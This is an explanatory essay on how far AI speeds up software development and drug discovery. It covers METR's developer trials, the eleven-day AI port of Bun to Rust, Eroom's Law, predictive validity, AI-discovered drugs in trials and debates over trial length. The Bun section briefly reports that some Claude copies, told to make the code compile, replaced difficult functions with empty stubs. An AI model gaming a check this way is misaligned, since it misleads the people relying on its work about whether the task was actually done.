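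METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) calls the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them by hand, and one avoided submitting work that would take him two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Leaving out the tasks and people that gain most from AI lowers the estimate, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, but it cannot say by how much.

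The type of project also matters. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Developers in METR's first group worked on mature projects they knew well, which may partly explain why AI slowed them down.

### How much code AI writes

AI companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Outside the AI companies, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates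 that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, based on a program trained to recognise AI-written code.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to productivity. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end. If people had kept writing as many pull requests as before, output would have risen tenfold, but it rose 1.5 to 2 times. In the description of their data, Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI's 29% share raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. Developers still have to specify what they want, read the result and fix it, and AI writes some code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

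Anthropic also said that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR used this figure and standard economic models to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers (Kwa, 2026). He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which is a large assumption because AI is known for writing long code. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

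Epoch AI tried to measure effort instead of lines of code. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex, whose code is public. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes came to more than 24 hours of such work. One such day proves little, because a contributor may finish several days' work on the same day, but it is harder to explain the growth in such days that way.

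### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

The strongest case against the weak-link view of software comes from a single project, Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of the web, outside a browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Its developers had written 535,496 lines of it in the language Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory after use. Mistakes in releasing memory caused many of Bun's crashes. Another language, Rust, rejects most such mistakes before the program runs. But Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, thought rewriting it in Rust would take a small team a year, during which they could not fix bugs or add features.

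In May 2026 Sumner used AI to port Bun to Rust in 11 days, running about 64 copies of Claude at a time (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). By Bun's own count, the work took 6,778 commits and cost about $165,000 at the model's public price. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year, roughly 33 times as long. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used.

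Most projects lack the conditions that made this possible. The old program was an exact specification of the new one, so nobody had to decide what the software should do. Bun's tests, which contained more than a million checks, were written in TypeScript rather than Zig or Rust, so they worked on the new version unchanged. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, so that they would not simply accept it.

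At first, copies of Claude sharing the same files undid one another's work, and Sumner had to divide them into four groups and forbid certain commands. When he told them to make the code compile, meaning that the computer accepts it as valid Rust, some replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. He then told the reviewers to reject such workarounds. The full set of tests was much harder to cheat, and he checked himself that the tests were really running.

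In Brooks's terms, the difficulty of the port was almost entirely accidental, because people had settled the essential questions over the previous five years. The port is therefore consistent with his argument, which allows for a tenfold gain from removing accidental work when that work makes up nine tenths of the job. The project shows that such jobs exist, even in large and complicated programs. Sumner says that, realistically, the port would otherwise never have been done, so a productivity estimate based only on work that people already do would have missed it.

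Nobody could read a million new lines of code in 11 days, so Sumner read some of them beside the original and otherwise relied on the tests and the AI reviewers. These checks missed 19 bugs, which the team has since fixed, while the new version fixed 128 old ones. Checking the code also took longer than writing it. Sumner published his account on 8 July, eight weeks after merging the code. The team had gone through 11 rounds of security review in that time, and ordinary users could still get the Rust version only as a test release.

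### How fast organisations change

People still have to adopt software once it is finished. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. They distinguish four stages: improving AI methods, building useful products, people adopting those products, and organisations changing how they work around them. The last two depend on how quickly people learn new habits and firms rewrite their procedures, which better models do little to speed up.

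Their main example is the electric factory. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. He and colleagues compare their company's experience with a similar delay in the 1970s to 1990s, when computers brought large gains only after firms had reorganised around them. The order to double output had almost no effect by itself. The company reached its target in the tenth month, after it had rebuilt its review process around AI.

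Some argue that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. A 2024 survey by Alexander Bick and colleagues found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, whereas personal computers reached 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive while chatbots are free to try, and that the same survey estimated that AI was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Programmers now use AI far more heavily. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, more than 70% of developers said they use it every day.

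Firms are adopting AI more slowly. The share of American firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms, though new technologies often spread faster after a slow start. The figure also counts all firms equally, regardless of size. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, according to the consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026). But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

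Flat profits fit the view that firms have not yet reorganised, but they are weak evidence for it. Competing firms that save money in the same way often have to pass the savings on to customers, so AI could raise productivity a good deal without raising profits. The census figures are better evidence of slow adoption, although they do not measure how much each firm uses AI.

Adoption can also be almost instant when users have nothing to change. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on Bun, and Anthropic switched it to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his own copy. Sumner says that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". But someone with a new app has to persuade people to look for it and change what they do, and AI could not do that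 for the developers in Demirer and colleagues' study.

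## Why drug candidates fail

Bun's creator could rewrite it in 11 days because he had more than a million automatic checks to run on the new code. Drug developers have no comparable checks. They can only be sure that a drug helps patients by giving it to them, and until then they rely on tests in dishes and animals, which often give misleading results. About 90% of the candidates that enter human trials never win approval, mainly because they are toxic or ineffective, according to *Precision Medicine Through Network Language*.

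### From a target to the first evidence in patients

Most projects begin with a target, usually a protein whose activity seems to drive a disease. In psoriasis, which causes scaly patches on the skin, one target is TYK2, an enzyme that helps pass on the immune signals behind the inflammation. Chemists look for a molecule that binds to the target and changes what it does, either by screening a library of compounds or by designing new ones. Besides binding to its target, a drug has to reach the right tissue in sufficient amounts, avoid affecting most other proteins, be safe and help the patient (Shaywitz, 2026, *AI in Drug R&D*). Databases list more than a million molecules that act on some biological target, but only thousands of drugs are on the market.

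The cell and animal tests that follow often use a disease model, an imitation of the human disease, such as a mouse whose skin researchers have inflamed with a chemical. If the results look good, the company starts trials in people. In Phase I, it gives the drug to 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. In Phase II, it treats up to several hundred patients to see whether the drug seems to work. In Phase III, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group of patients.

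About 70% of drugs move on from Phase I and about 33% from Phase II, according to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Of 100 drugs that enter trials, about 30 therefore drop out in Phase I and 47 in Phase II. Success in Phase I depends mostly on whether the molecule stays in the body long enough without being toxic. Phase II usually gives researchers their first good evidence on whether acting on the target helps people with the disease. According to the trade journal Drug Target Review, many drugs that fail late reach their target and act on it as intended, but fail because the theory of the disease was incomplete.

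### Eroom's Law

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the FDA approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Jack Scannell, who studies the economics of drug research, and three colleagues described this decline in 2012 and called it Eroom's Law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Over the 60 years, the number fell 80- to 100-fold, which means the cost of each new drug rose about 8% a year.

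Meanwhile, the tools of drug research became much faster and cheaper. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. Since the mid-1990s, the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold. If making and screening molecules had been the bottleneck, new drugs should have become much cheaper to develop.

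Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes in 2012:

- The "better than the Beatles" problem: a new drug has to compete with every good old one, many of which are now cheap. Songwriters would face the same problem if people never tired of Beatles records.
- The cautious regulator: regulators have gradually accepted less risk, so companies have to provide more evidence.
- The tendency to throw money at it: companies add people and complexity to their research in the hope of getting ahead of their rivals.
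- The bias towards basic research and brute force: companies replaced slow tests in animals with fast tests of single proteins, and overestimated how much this would improve their chances.

The first three could make drugs more expensive even if the science were going well. But drug candidates are also more likely to fail in trials than they were in the 1970s, which higher spending alone would not explain. Stricter regulators and a decline in the quality of the candidates could each explain part of the increase.

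The fall in output seems to have stopped around 2010. Scannell and Bosley saw a real rise in approvals from about 2012, and a 2020 analysis that Scannell co-wrote found that approvals per dollar had also risen since 2010. The opinion piece *Cancer medicines* dates the reversal to the 1990s and credits cancer drugs aimed at particular molecules, but measured output kept falling until 2010. Scannell and Bosley also credit cancer drugs, along with drugs for rare diseases that have a simple genetic cause, because researchers can match their tests to these diseases more closely. However, regulators often accept smaller trials for rare diseases, so cheaper trials may explain some of the improvement.

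The recovery has not changed the odds in trials much. About 12% of drug candidates win approval, a rate that has changed little in decades, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. The research firm IQVIA (2026) finds that new investment and technology have not yet made drug development faster or more efficient across the industry.

### More candidates or better predictions

Scannell and Bosley tried to explain how drug research could get worse while its tools got better. Their explanation centers on predictive validity, or how well a laboratory or animal test predicts a drug's effects in patients. They measure it as a correlation, r. If r is 1, the test ranks candidates in the same order as patients' results would. If r is 0, choosing by the test is no better than choosing at random.

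A simple calculation shows why r matters so much. Suppose a laboratory scores N candidates and develops the one with the best score. Measure both the scores and the real effects in standard deviations from the average candidate. The real effect of any candidate then has two parts:

real effect = r × score + a part unrelated to the score

The unrelated part averages zero, so the winner's expected effect is r times its score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 averages about 2.5 and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. The expected effect of the winner is therefore:

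| Candidates tested | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 1.93 | 3.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.97 | 2.43 | 3.89 |

With r at 0.5, testing 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the expected effect from 1.25 to 1.93. Raising r to 0.8 and still testing only 100 candidates gives a slightly larger expected effect. The laboratory would have to test about 20,000 candidates to match it with r at 0.5.

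Smaller gains in r also help. For a laboratory that screens 100 candidates, raising r from 0.3 to 0.4 helps about as much as screening 14 times as many. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as screening 4.5 times as many.

Scannell and Bosley use the same bell curves but calculate the share of chosen candidates that would eventually succeed. Over much of the range they studied, adding 0.1 to r raised this share more than screening ten times as many candidates did. When r was close to 0, even screening thousands of times as many hardly helped. They suspect that most drug scientists would dismiss a difference of 0.1 in r as noise but be impressed by a tenfold increase in screening.

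Adding more tests does not easily make up for poor ones. In one example, one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with an r of 0.9 finds one good drug for every 14 candidates screened. Two tests in a row with an r of 0.7 need 33 candidates, and three with an r of 0.6 need 70. A second test can even make the choice worse if it mostly repeats the first and predicts patients' results poorly. Agreement between a mouse test and a cell test therefore does not show that either one predicts what will happen in people.

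They also theorize that predictive validity might have fallen because good disease models lead to good treatments, which leaves researchers with less reason to use those models. Researchers then move on to diseases that have only poor models. In the mid-20th century, researchers often tried drugs on people early. They tested few molecules, often in badly designed studies, but the results came from the species the drugs were meant to treat.

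No one has measured such a decline, and Scannell and Bosley offer it as a hypothesis. Measuring r directly would require giving patients many candidates, including those that failed laboratory tests. As Scannell and Bosley partly acknowledge, the theory is a version of the claim that people find the easy things first. It is more useful than the usual version because it identifies what has run out, and researchers can try to make more of it.

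In this calculation, an AI that designs molecules faster raises N, which adds little when r is low, while an AI that improves predictions of what happens in patients raises r. Training an AI on existing laboratory data does not automatically raise r, because even an AI that predicted a test's results perfectly would predict patients' results only as well as the test does. According to Shaywitz, Scannell has remarked that with data from poor biological models, AI just produces wrong answers faster.

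### How AI-discovered drugs have fared

Jayatunga and colleagues published the first systematic count of AI-discovered drugs in trials in 2024. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies founded around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises what they counted as AI-discovered: small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines that AI had discovered, existing drugs for which AI had suggested a new use, and compounds aimed at a target that AI had identified. A drug could therefore count even if chemists had designed the molecule in the ordinary way.

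By the end of 2023, 24 of these drugs had Phase I results, and 21 of them had succeeded, or about 87%, compared with the usual industry rate of 40–65%. Only ten had Phase II results, and four of those had succeeded, which is about the historical average. Nearly all the drugs were still in trials.

The Phase I result is fairly strong, since even with 24 drugs the 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 97%. But that range includes the FDA's own figure for ordinary drugs, about 70%. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* also reports Andreas Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. An existing drug being tested for a new use has usually passed safety tests already.

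Four of ten AI drugs succeeded in Phase II. With a confidence interval of 12% to 74%, that is too few drugs to show much about whether AI drugs do better or worse than others. The industry average used for comparison is also uncertain. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the investment research firm PitchBook puts it at 29% and so counts 40% as an improvement. But ten ordinary drugs with a 29% chance each would produce four or more successes about a third of the time. PitchBook suggests that the high Phase I rates may reflect better choice of targets. This seems unlikely, because a badly chosen target would mostly cause failures in Phase II.

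The 2024 figures also show that a higher Phase I pass rate helps little by itself. If 53 of 100 ordinary drugs pass Phase I and 40% of those pass Phase II, 21 get through both. With AI's 87% pass rate in Phase I, 35 would get through both. But companies would have to run about 87 Phase II programmes instead of 53, and three would still fail for every two that succeeded.

Later counts are larger but have not settled whether AI raises success rates. An analysis presented at a cancer conference in 2026 found 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Of these, 60 had completed Phase I, though not necessarily successfully. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of AI companies' drugs advance from Phase II, compared with 29% for the industry, but does not give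 the number of drugs. IQVIA also reports higher success rates at small companies built around AI. If these companies choose easier diseases or proven targets, their rates would be higher even without AI, so a fair comparison would match their drugs with similar ones from other companies.

People selling AI-discovered drugs have been fairly cautious too. Ren Feng, co-chief executive of Insilico Medicine, one of the best-known AI drug companies, has a commercial interest in claiming that AI drugs succeed more often in trials. But he said in 2026 that they had not yet shown a higher success rate, because too few had finished late-stage development (City News Service, *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*, 2026).

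Several well-known candidates failed because they did too little for patients. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion reported limited benefit from its drug REC-994, and Exscientia stopped a programme against a target called A2A after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of this kind did not work well. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get beyond an early trial. Exscientia's is the clearest case in which a better-designed molecule would not have helped, because a rival's results with a different molecule were enough to end the programme.

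### The first Phase III results

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that blocks TYK2, is the drug furthest along in development that can arguably be called an AI drug. The biotech company Nimbus discovered it, and the Japanese drugmaker Takeda bought it for $4 billion. Its two main Phase III trials enrolled 1,801 patients, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. The table shows the share of patients whose skin had improved by at least 90% on a standard severity score after 16 weeks, as reported in Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026).

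| Treatment | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | 61.3% | 51.9% |
| Apremilast, an older pill | 16.8% | 15.9% |
| Placebo | 5% | 4% |

In a separate trial, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks. Takeda said this was more than 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that also blocks TYK2 (BioSpace, *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*). The FDA has accepted Takeda's application and should decide in the first quarter of 2027. No AI-discovered drug had full approval as of October 2026.

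These are large effects in large trials, so there is little doubt that the drug works. It is harder to say how much credit AI deserves, because Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Sotyktu had also already shown that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a proven target, but no evidence that AI can choose the target.

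Rentosertib, from Insilico, is a better test of that. The company says that AI both picked its target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, Insilico went from target to a candidate ready for final safety tests in 18 months, compared with a typical three to four years. In a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity improved more at higher doses. That is encouraging, but the groups were so small that a few unusual cases could change the result. A Phase III trial of 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites began in 2026, and City News Service expects it to run until the end of 2029.

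### Can AI choose better targets?

Optimists reply that AI has so far focused on molecules because that was the easy part, and that it can also improve the choice of target and the disease models. There is good evidence that choosing better targets would help. Drugs are 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics links the target to the disease, and 3.7 times as likely when the link comes from a disease caused by a single gene, according to a 2024 study by Minikel and colleagues cited in deepphenotype's *Sources & Evidence*. Part of the difference may arise because genetically simple diseases are easier to treat. Even so, the effect is much larger than anything AI has yet shown in Phase II.

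AI could find such links faster or predict them where genetics offers no clue. Greka argues in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology* (2026) that the central problem is predicting how human cells respond to any change that causes disease. If AI could do that, researchers could choose targets with much more confidence. Robin, a system described in *Nature* in May 2026, is an early example of AI suggesting treatments. It proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, according to ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026). Trials are needed to show whether the drug helps patients with that disease.

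Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, agrees that AI will eventually transform medicine but thinks that even a clever system cannot reason its way to cures from existing knowledge alone. As Shaywitz describes her argument, drug discovery involves finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to patients. AI has made the most progress on the second step. Researchers now design drugs well, she says, but often for the wrong targets. In the 2024 pipeline, about a quarter of drug-target pairings involved only 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. The number of new targets entering the pipeline each year had fallen sharply, although the pipeline had nearly doubled in a decade.

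Koller argues that AI improves fastest when it gets quick, cheap and accurate feedback, while a drug developer may wait years to learn whether a dementia treatment slowed the disease. The data also cover much less biology than their size suggests, because the hundreds of millions of measurements from single cells come from a small number of cell types and a small number of experimental changes to them. She wants researchers to measure more human biology and build models of particular diseases, which she thinks can work without a complete model of the body.

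In August 2026, Andreas Bender and colleagues, including Scannell and Shaywitz, made a similar case in a Perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. They modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates at each stage of drug development and found that raising the success rate in trials, especially in Phase II, would help most. Yet AI work is concentrated on finding molecules that bind to a target, where data are plentiful. Bender and his colleagues found little evidence that AI had improved results that matter to patients.

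At a 29% success rate, a company needs to test about 3.4 drugs in Phase II for each one that succeeds. At 40%, it needs to test 2.5, about a quarter fewer. Designing the molecules twice as fast would not change the number of drugs it needs to test.

Bender and colleagues propose working backwards from the decisions that matter most, such as whether to start a Phase II trial. Researchers would first check that a laboratory measurement predicts what happens in patients, then collect it on a large scale and train AI on it. They would also judge an AI model by whether it changes those decisions. Two models can be equally accurate overall, but one may be better at finding the few molecules worth pursuing and the other at rejecting dangerous ones.

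This proposal is compatible with the optimists' hopes, but it requires a lot of new laboratory work before AI can contribute much. Amodei expects AI to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now need live animals to learn. This depends on the same work, because somebody has to establish which cells respond as a patient would.

Some companies are trying to predict trial results directly. BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up, simulates virtual patients and gave Reuters its forecasts for several trials in July 2026, before the results were known. Five of six have been right so far, according to KSL. The start-up predicted that Novartis's drug for a rare muscular dystrophy would bring no significant benefit, and the trial missed its goal in September. It wrongly predicted success for Novartis's heart drug pelacarsen. Publishing forecasts in advance is the right way to test such a system,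 but coin tosses would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time. A few dozen more forecasts would give a usable estimate of r.

Validating even a good early measurement takes a long time. To show that a blood test predicts whether a drug will slow a disease, researchers need both the test results and the patients' eventual outcomes, usually from several trials. Shaywitz, who worked on such measurements at Merck nearly two decades ago, recalls how much proof his colleagues wanted before they would stop a project because of one. Regulators ask for far more before they will accept a measurement in place of a patient's actual outcome. A company that pays for this work may get little in return, since its competitors can use the test too.

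## Clinical trials and drug approval

Until someone validates a test that predicts how patients will fare, a company has to wait and see what happens to them. A successful drug takes about eight years on average from its first dose in a person to approval. Part of that time depends on the disease, because a trial has to wait for patients to relapse or break bones. The rest comes from paperwork, contracts, patient recruitment and regulators' caution, all of which people could in principle change.

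### Where the time and money go

The most widely quoted figures come from the economists Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen. In 2016 they analysed confidential data from ten drug companies on 106 drugs.

| Stage | Average time until the next stage | Average cost per drug entering it (2013 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 months | $25 million |
| Phase II | 30 months | $59 million |
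| Phase III | 31 months | $255 million |
| Regulator's review | 16 months | – |

A few very expensive trials pull these averages up. In 2018 Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated that the median pivotal trial, the kind a company relies on for approval, cost $19 million. Companies often run several such trials for one drug, so this median is closer to the averages than it looks.

In the United States, a company must file an investigational new drug application (IND) before it gives a new drug to people. The application contains the animal results, the manufacturing method and the plan for the trial. The FDA then has 30 days to object, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, the federal government's auditor. An ethics board, called an institutional review board, also checks the plan. Preparing the application can take many months, much longer than the 30-day wait.

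The company then signs contracts with hospitals, ships them the drug and looks for patients who meet the trial's criteria. If ten hospitals each enrol two patients a month, a trial of 1,000 patients takes more than four years to fill. A hundred hospitals could fill it in five months, but the company would have to negotiate ten times as many contracts. These delays are organisational, as are the gaps between one phase and the next.

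How long doctors have to follow patients in a trial depends on how quickly the drug can affect the endpoint, the outcome that the trial measures. A tumour may shrink within weeks, but it takes years to show that a drug prevents strokes. Side effects also take time to appear. After the last results, the company writes its application for approval, which the FDA aims to review within about a year, or eight months for drugs it gives priority.

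### How many patients a trial needs

The size of a trial depends on both biology and rules. Many large trials count events, such as strokes or deaths, in a treated group and an equally large comparison group. A standard formula gives the number of events needed:

events needed ≈ 42 ÷ (ln r)²

Here r is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group. The 42 comes from two conventions. Regulators usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, and companies usually want a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose that 2% of untreated patients have an event each year and that doctors follow everyone for three years:

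| Drug cuts the risk by | Events needed | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 844 | 15,600 |
| 30% | 330 | 6,500 |
| 50% | 87 | 1,900 |
| 70% | 29 | 740 |

A trial of a drug that halves the risk needs about an eighth as many patients as a trial of one that cuts it by a fifth. The company could still enrol 15,600 patients and collect the 87 events it needs in four or five months, if the drug worked immediately and the regulator accepted such a short record of side effects. Very good drugs can therefore be tested much faster, which is a large part of Amodei's case for optimism.

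### Amodei's forecast

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He lists five things that would still limit it:

- The speed of the outside world: cells, animals and people respond at their own pace.
- Data: more intelligence doesn't help if nobody has made the necessary measurements.
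- Intrinsic complexity: small errors grow so quickly in some systems that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- Constraints from people: laws, ethics and habits rule out some fast methods.
- Physical laws: these are absolute.

Amodei expects AI eventually to find ways around every limit on progress except physical laws, for instance by improving the trial system or reducing the need for human trials.

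In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei bases his forecast for biology on a small number of discoveries, mostly tools for measuring or changing cells, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He guesses that about one of these comes along each year and that together they drive more than half of progress. He thinks AI could increase that rate at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

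His main evidence that clever people are the scarce input is that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and that researchers could have made many of them earlier. He notes that scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. This example is weaker than it sounds, because experiments did not show that CRISPR was a bacterial immune system until 2007, and researchers turned it into an editing tool about five years later. Scientists therefore spent much of the delay finding out what it did.

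Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take a certain number of rounds. He also thinks AI should do nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and directing people or robots to run them. An AI that only analysed existing data would achieve much less.

Amodei concedes that bureaucracy delays clinical trials unnecessarily, but argues that they are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so regulators need large studies to weigh the benefit against the harm. When a drug works very well, approval is much faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he argues that two would have been enough. He thinks trials would not prevent his forecast from coming true if a drug took about a year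 from start to finish and companies tested many at once.

The forecast depends heavily on that one-year figure. At today's average of eight years per drug, researchers can complete only one round of trials in a decade, which leaves no time to use the results to design a better drug and get it approved. At one year per drug, they could complete several rounds.

### Likely to work, or very effective

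The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), agreed with much of Amodei's essay but expected slower progress, though he did not say how much slower. He thought human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints limit progress more than Amodei believes.

Ruxandra Teslo makes the more detailed objection in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She is a geneticist who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which campaigns for more, faster and more informative trials. In a later interview, Amodei had told Patel that trials might take one year as AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies that this confuses a drug's chance of success with the length of its trial. Doctors still have to recruit patients and follow them, however confident everyone is about the drug.

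Amodei and Teslo are partly talking about different things. In the example above, a trial of a drug that is certain to cut stroke risk by 20% still needs about 15,600 patients, because the effect is small. A trial of a drug that cuts the risk by 70% needs far fewer. Better prediction of which drugs work would therefore reduce the number of failed trials but not make each trial much shorter, while stronger drugs would shorten trials. Teslo acknowledges that companies can stop a trial early if the benefit is overwhelming, but says this isn't a general solution. A 70% reduction is also harder to achieve against a good older drug than against a placebo.

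Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many women after menopause, is her best example. Researchers can imitate it by removing a rat's ovaries, and the rat's bones then respond to drugs much as a woman's do. Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with about 57.8% for all diseases. Only two candidates remain in late-stage trials, even though the argument about predictive validity implies that osteoporosis should be an excellent field for drug companies.

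The biology and the animal model were both good, but proving that a drug worked cost too much. Teslo blames the endpoint, broken bones, which are fairly rare even among people at high risk and depend on falls and age as well as on bone strength. A Phase III trial therefore usually enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

Another possible reason is the "better than the Beatles" problem, since doctors already have cheap and fairly effective osteoporosis drugs. The high cost of proving that a drug works probably explains some of the lost investment, but this example can't show how much.

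Teslo also cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which isolates the effect of trial length a little better. The FDA accepted quick substitute measures in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending. The two groups differ in other ways, which could explain part of the gap. The study estimated that each year cut from the time to market would raise research spending by 7% to 23%, because a company's patent runs down while it waits. If the estimate is roughly right, faster trials would lead companies to develop more drugs, as well as bringing each one to market sooner.

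Teslo also concludes that if AI designs better drugs for every disease and trials stay as they are, money will go to diseases with quick endpoints, such as cancer. Ageing would come last, since showing that a drug lengthens life could mean following thousands of people for decades.

### Could AI shorten the wait?

Some readers of Amodei's essay think he is too cautious. They argue that AI would surpass the best human scientists and could soon put more thought into a problem than people have put into any subject so far. Such an effort might find a way around a slow experiment. These readers also expect robots to run far more experiments than people can.

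Robots would help collect data from cells and animals, but osteoporosis trials would still have to wait for women's bones to break. Researchers can shorten that wait by using a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that reliably predicts the outcome. For osteoporosis, the obvious choice is bone density, which doctors can measure with a scan. If a drug raises density enough, researchers can infer that it prevents fractures.

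It took 12 years to get bone density qualified as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis drug trials. Teslo studied the effort and concluded that the science was not the obstacle. The evidence was scattered among companies that had run earlier trials, few people had a reason to pay for the work, and the regulatory process was long and unclear. AI could search past trials for other surrogate endpoints without waiting for new patients to fall ill, but it would need the companies' data first. For diseases that no drug has yet slowed, such trials hardly exist, so AI would have much less to learn from.

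### Learning from small trials

Others object to Teslo's project because they think companies should focus on making better drugs. They say that making trials easier treats biotechnology like a casino, where companies place more bets and expose more patients to bad drugs. In *Clinic-in-the-Loop* (2026), Teslo answers that researchers also learn from trials how to make drugs better. She distinguishes large Phase III trials, which mainly confirm that a drug works, from small early trials, which are best for learning.

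In CAR-T therapy, doctors take immune cells from a patient's blood, engineer them to attack cancer cells and put them back. The first versions killed cancer cells in the laboratory but did little lasting good in patients. Researchers then ran trials of fewer than ten people, tracked the engineered cells in the patients' blood and found that the cells had reached the cancer but soon died out. Immunologists already knew that such cells need a second signal to keep working, so researchers added one.

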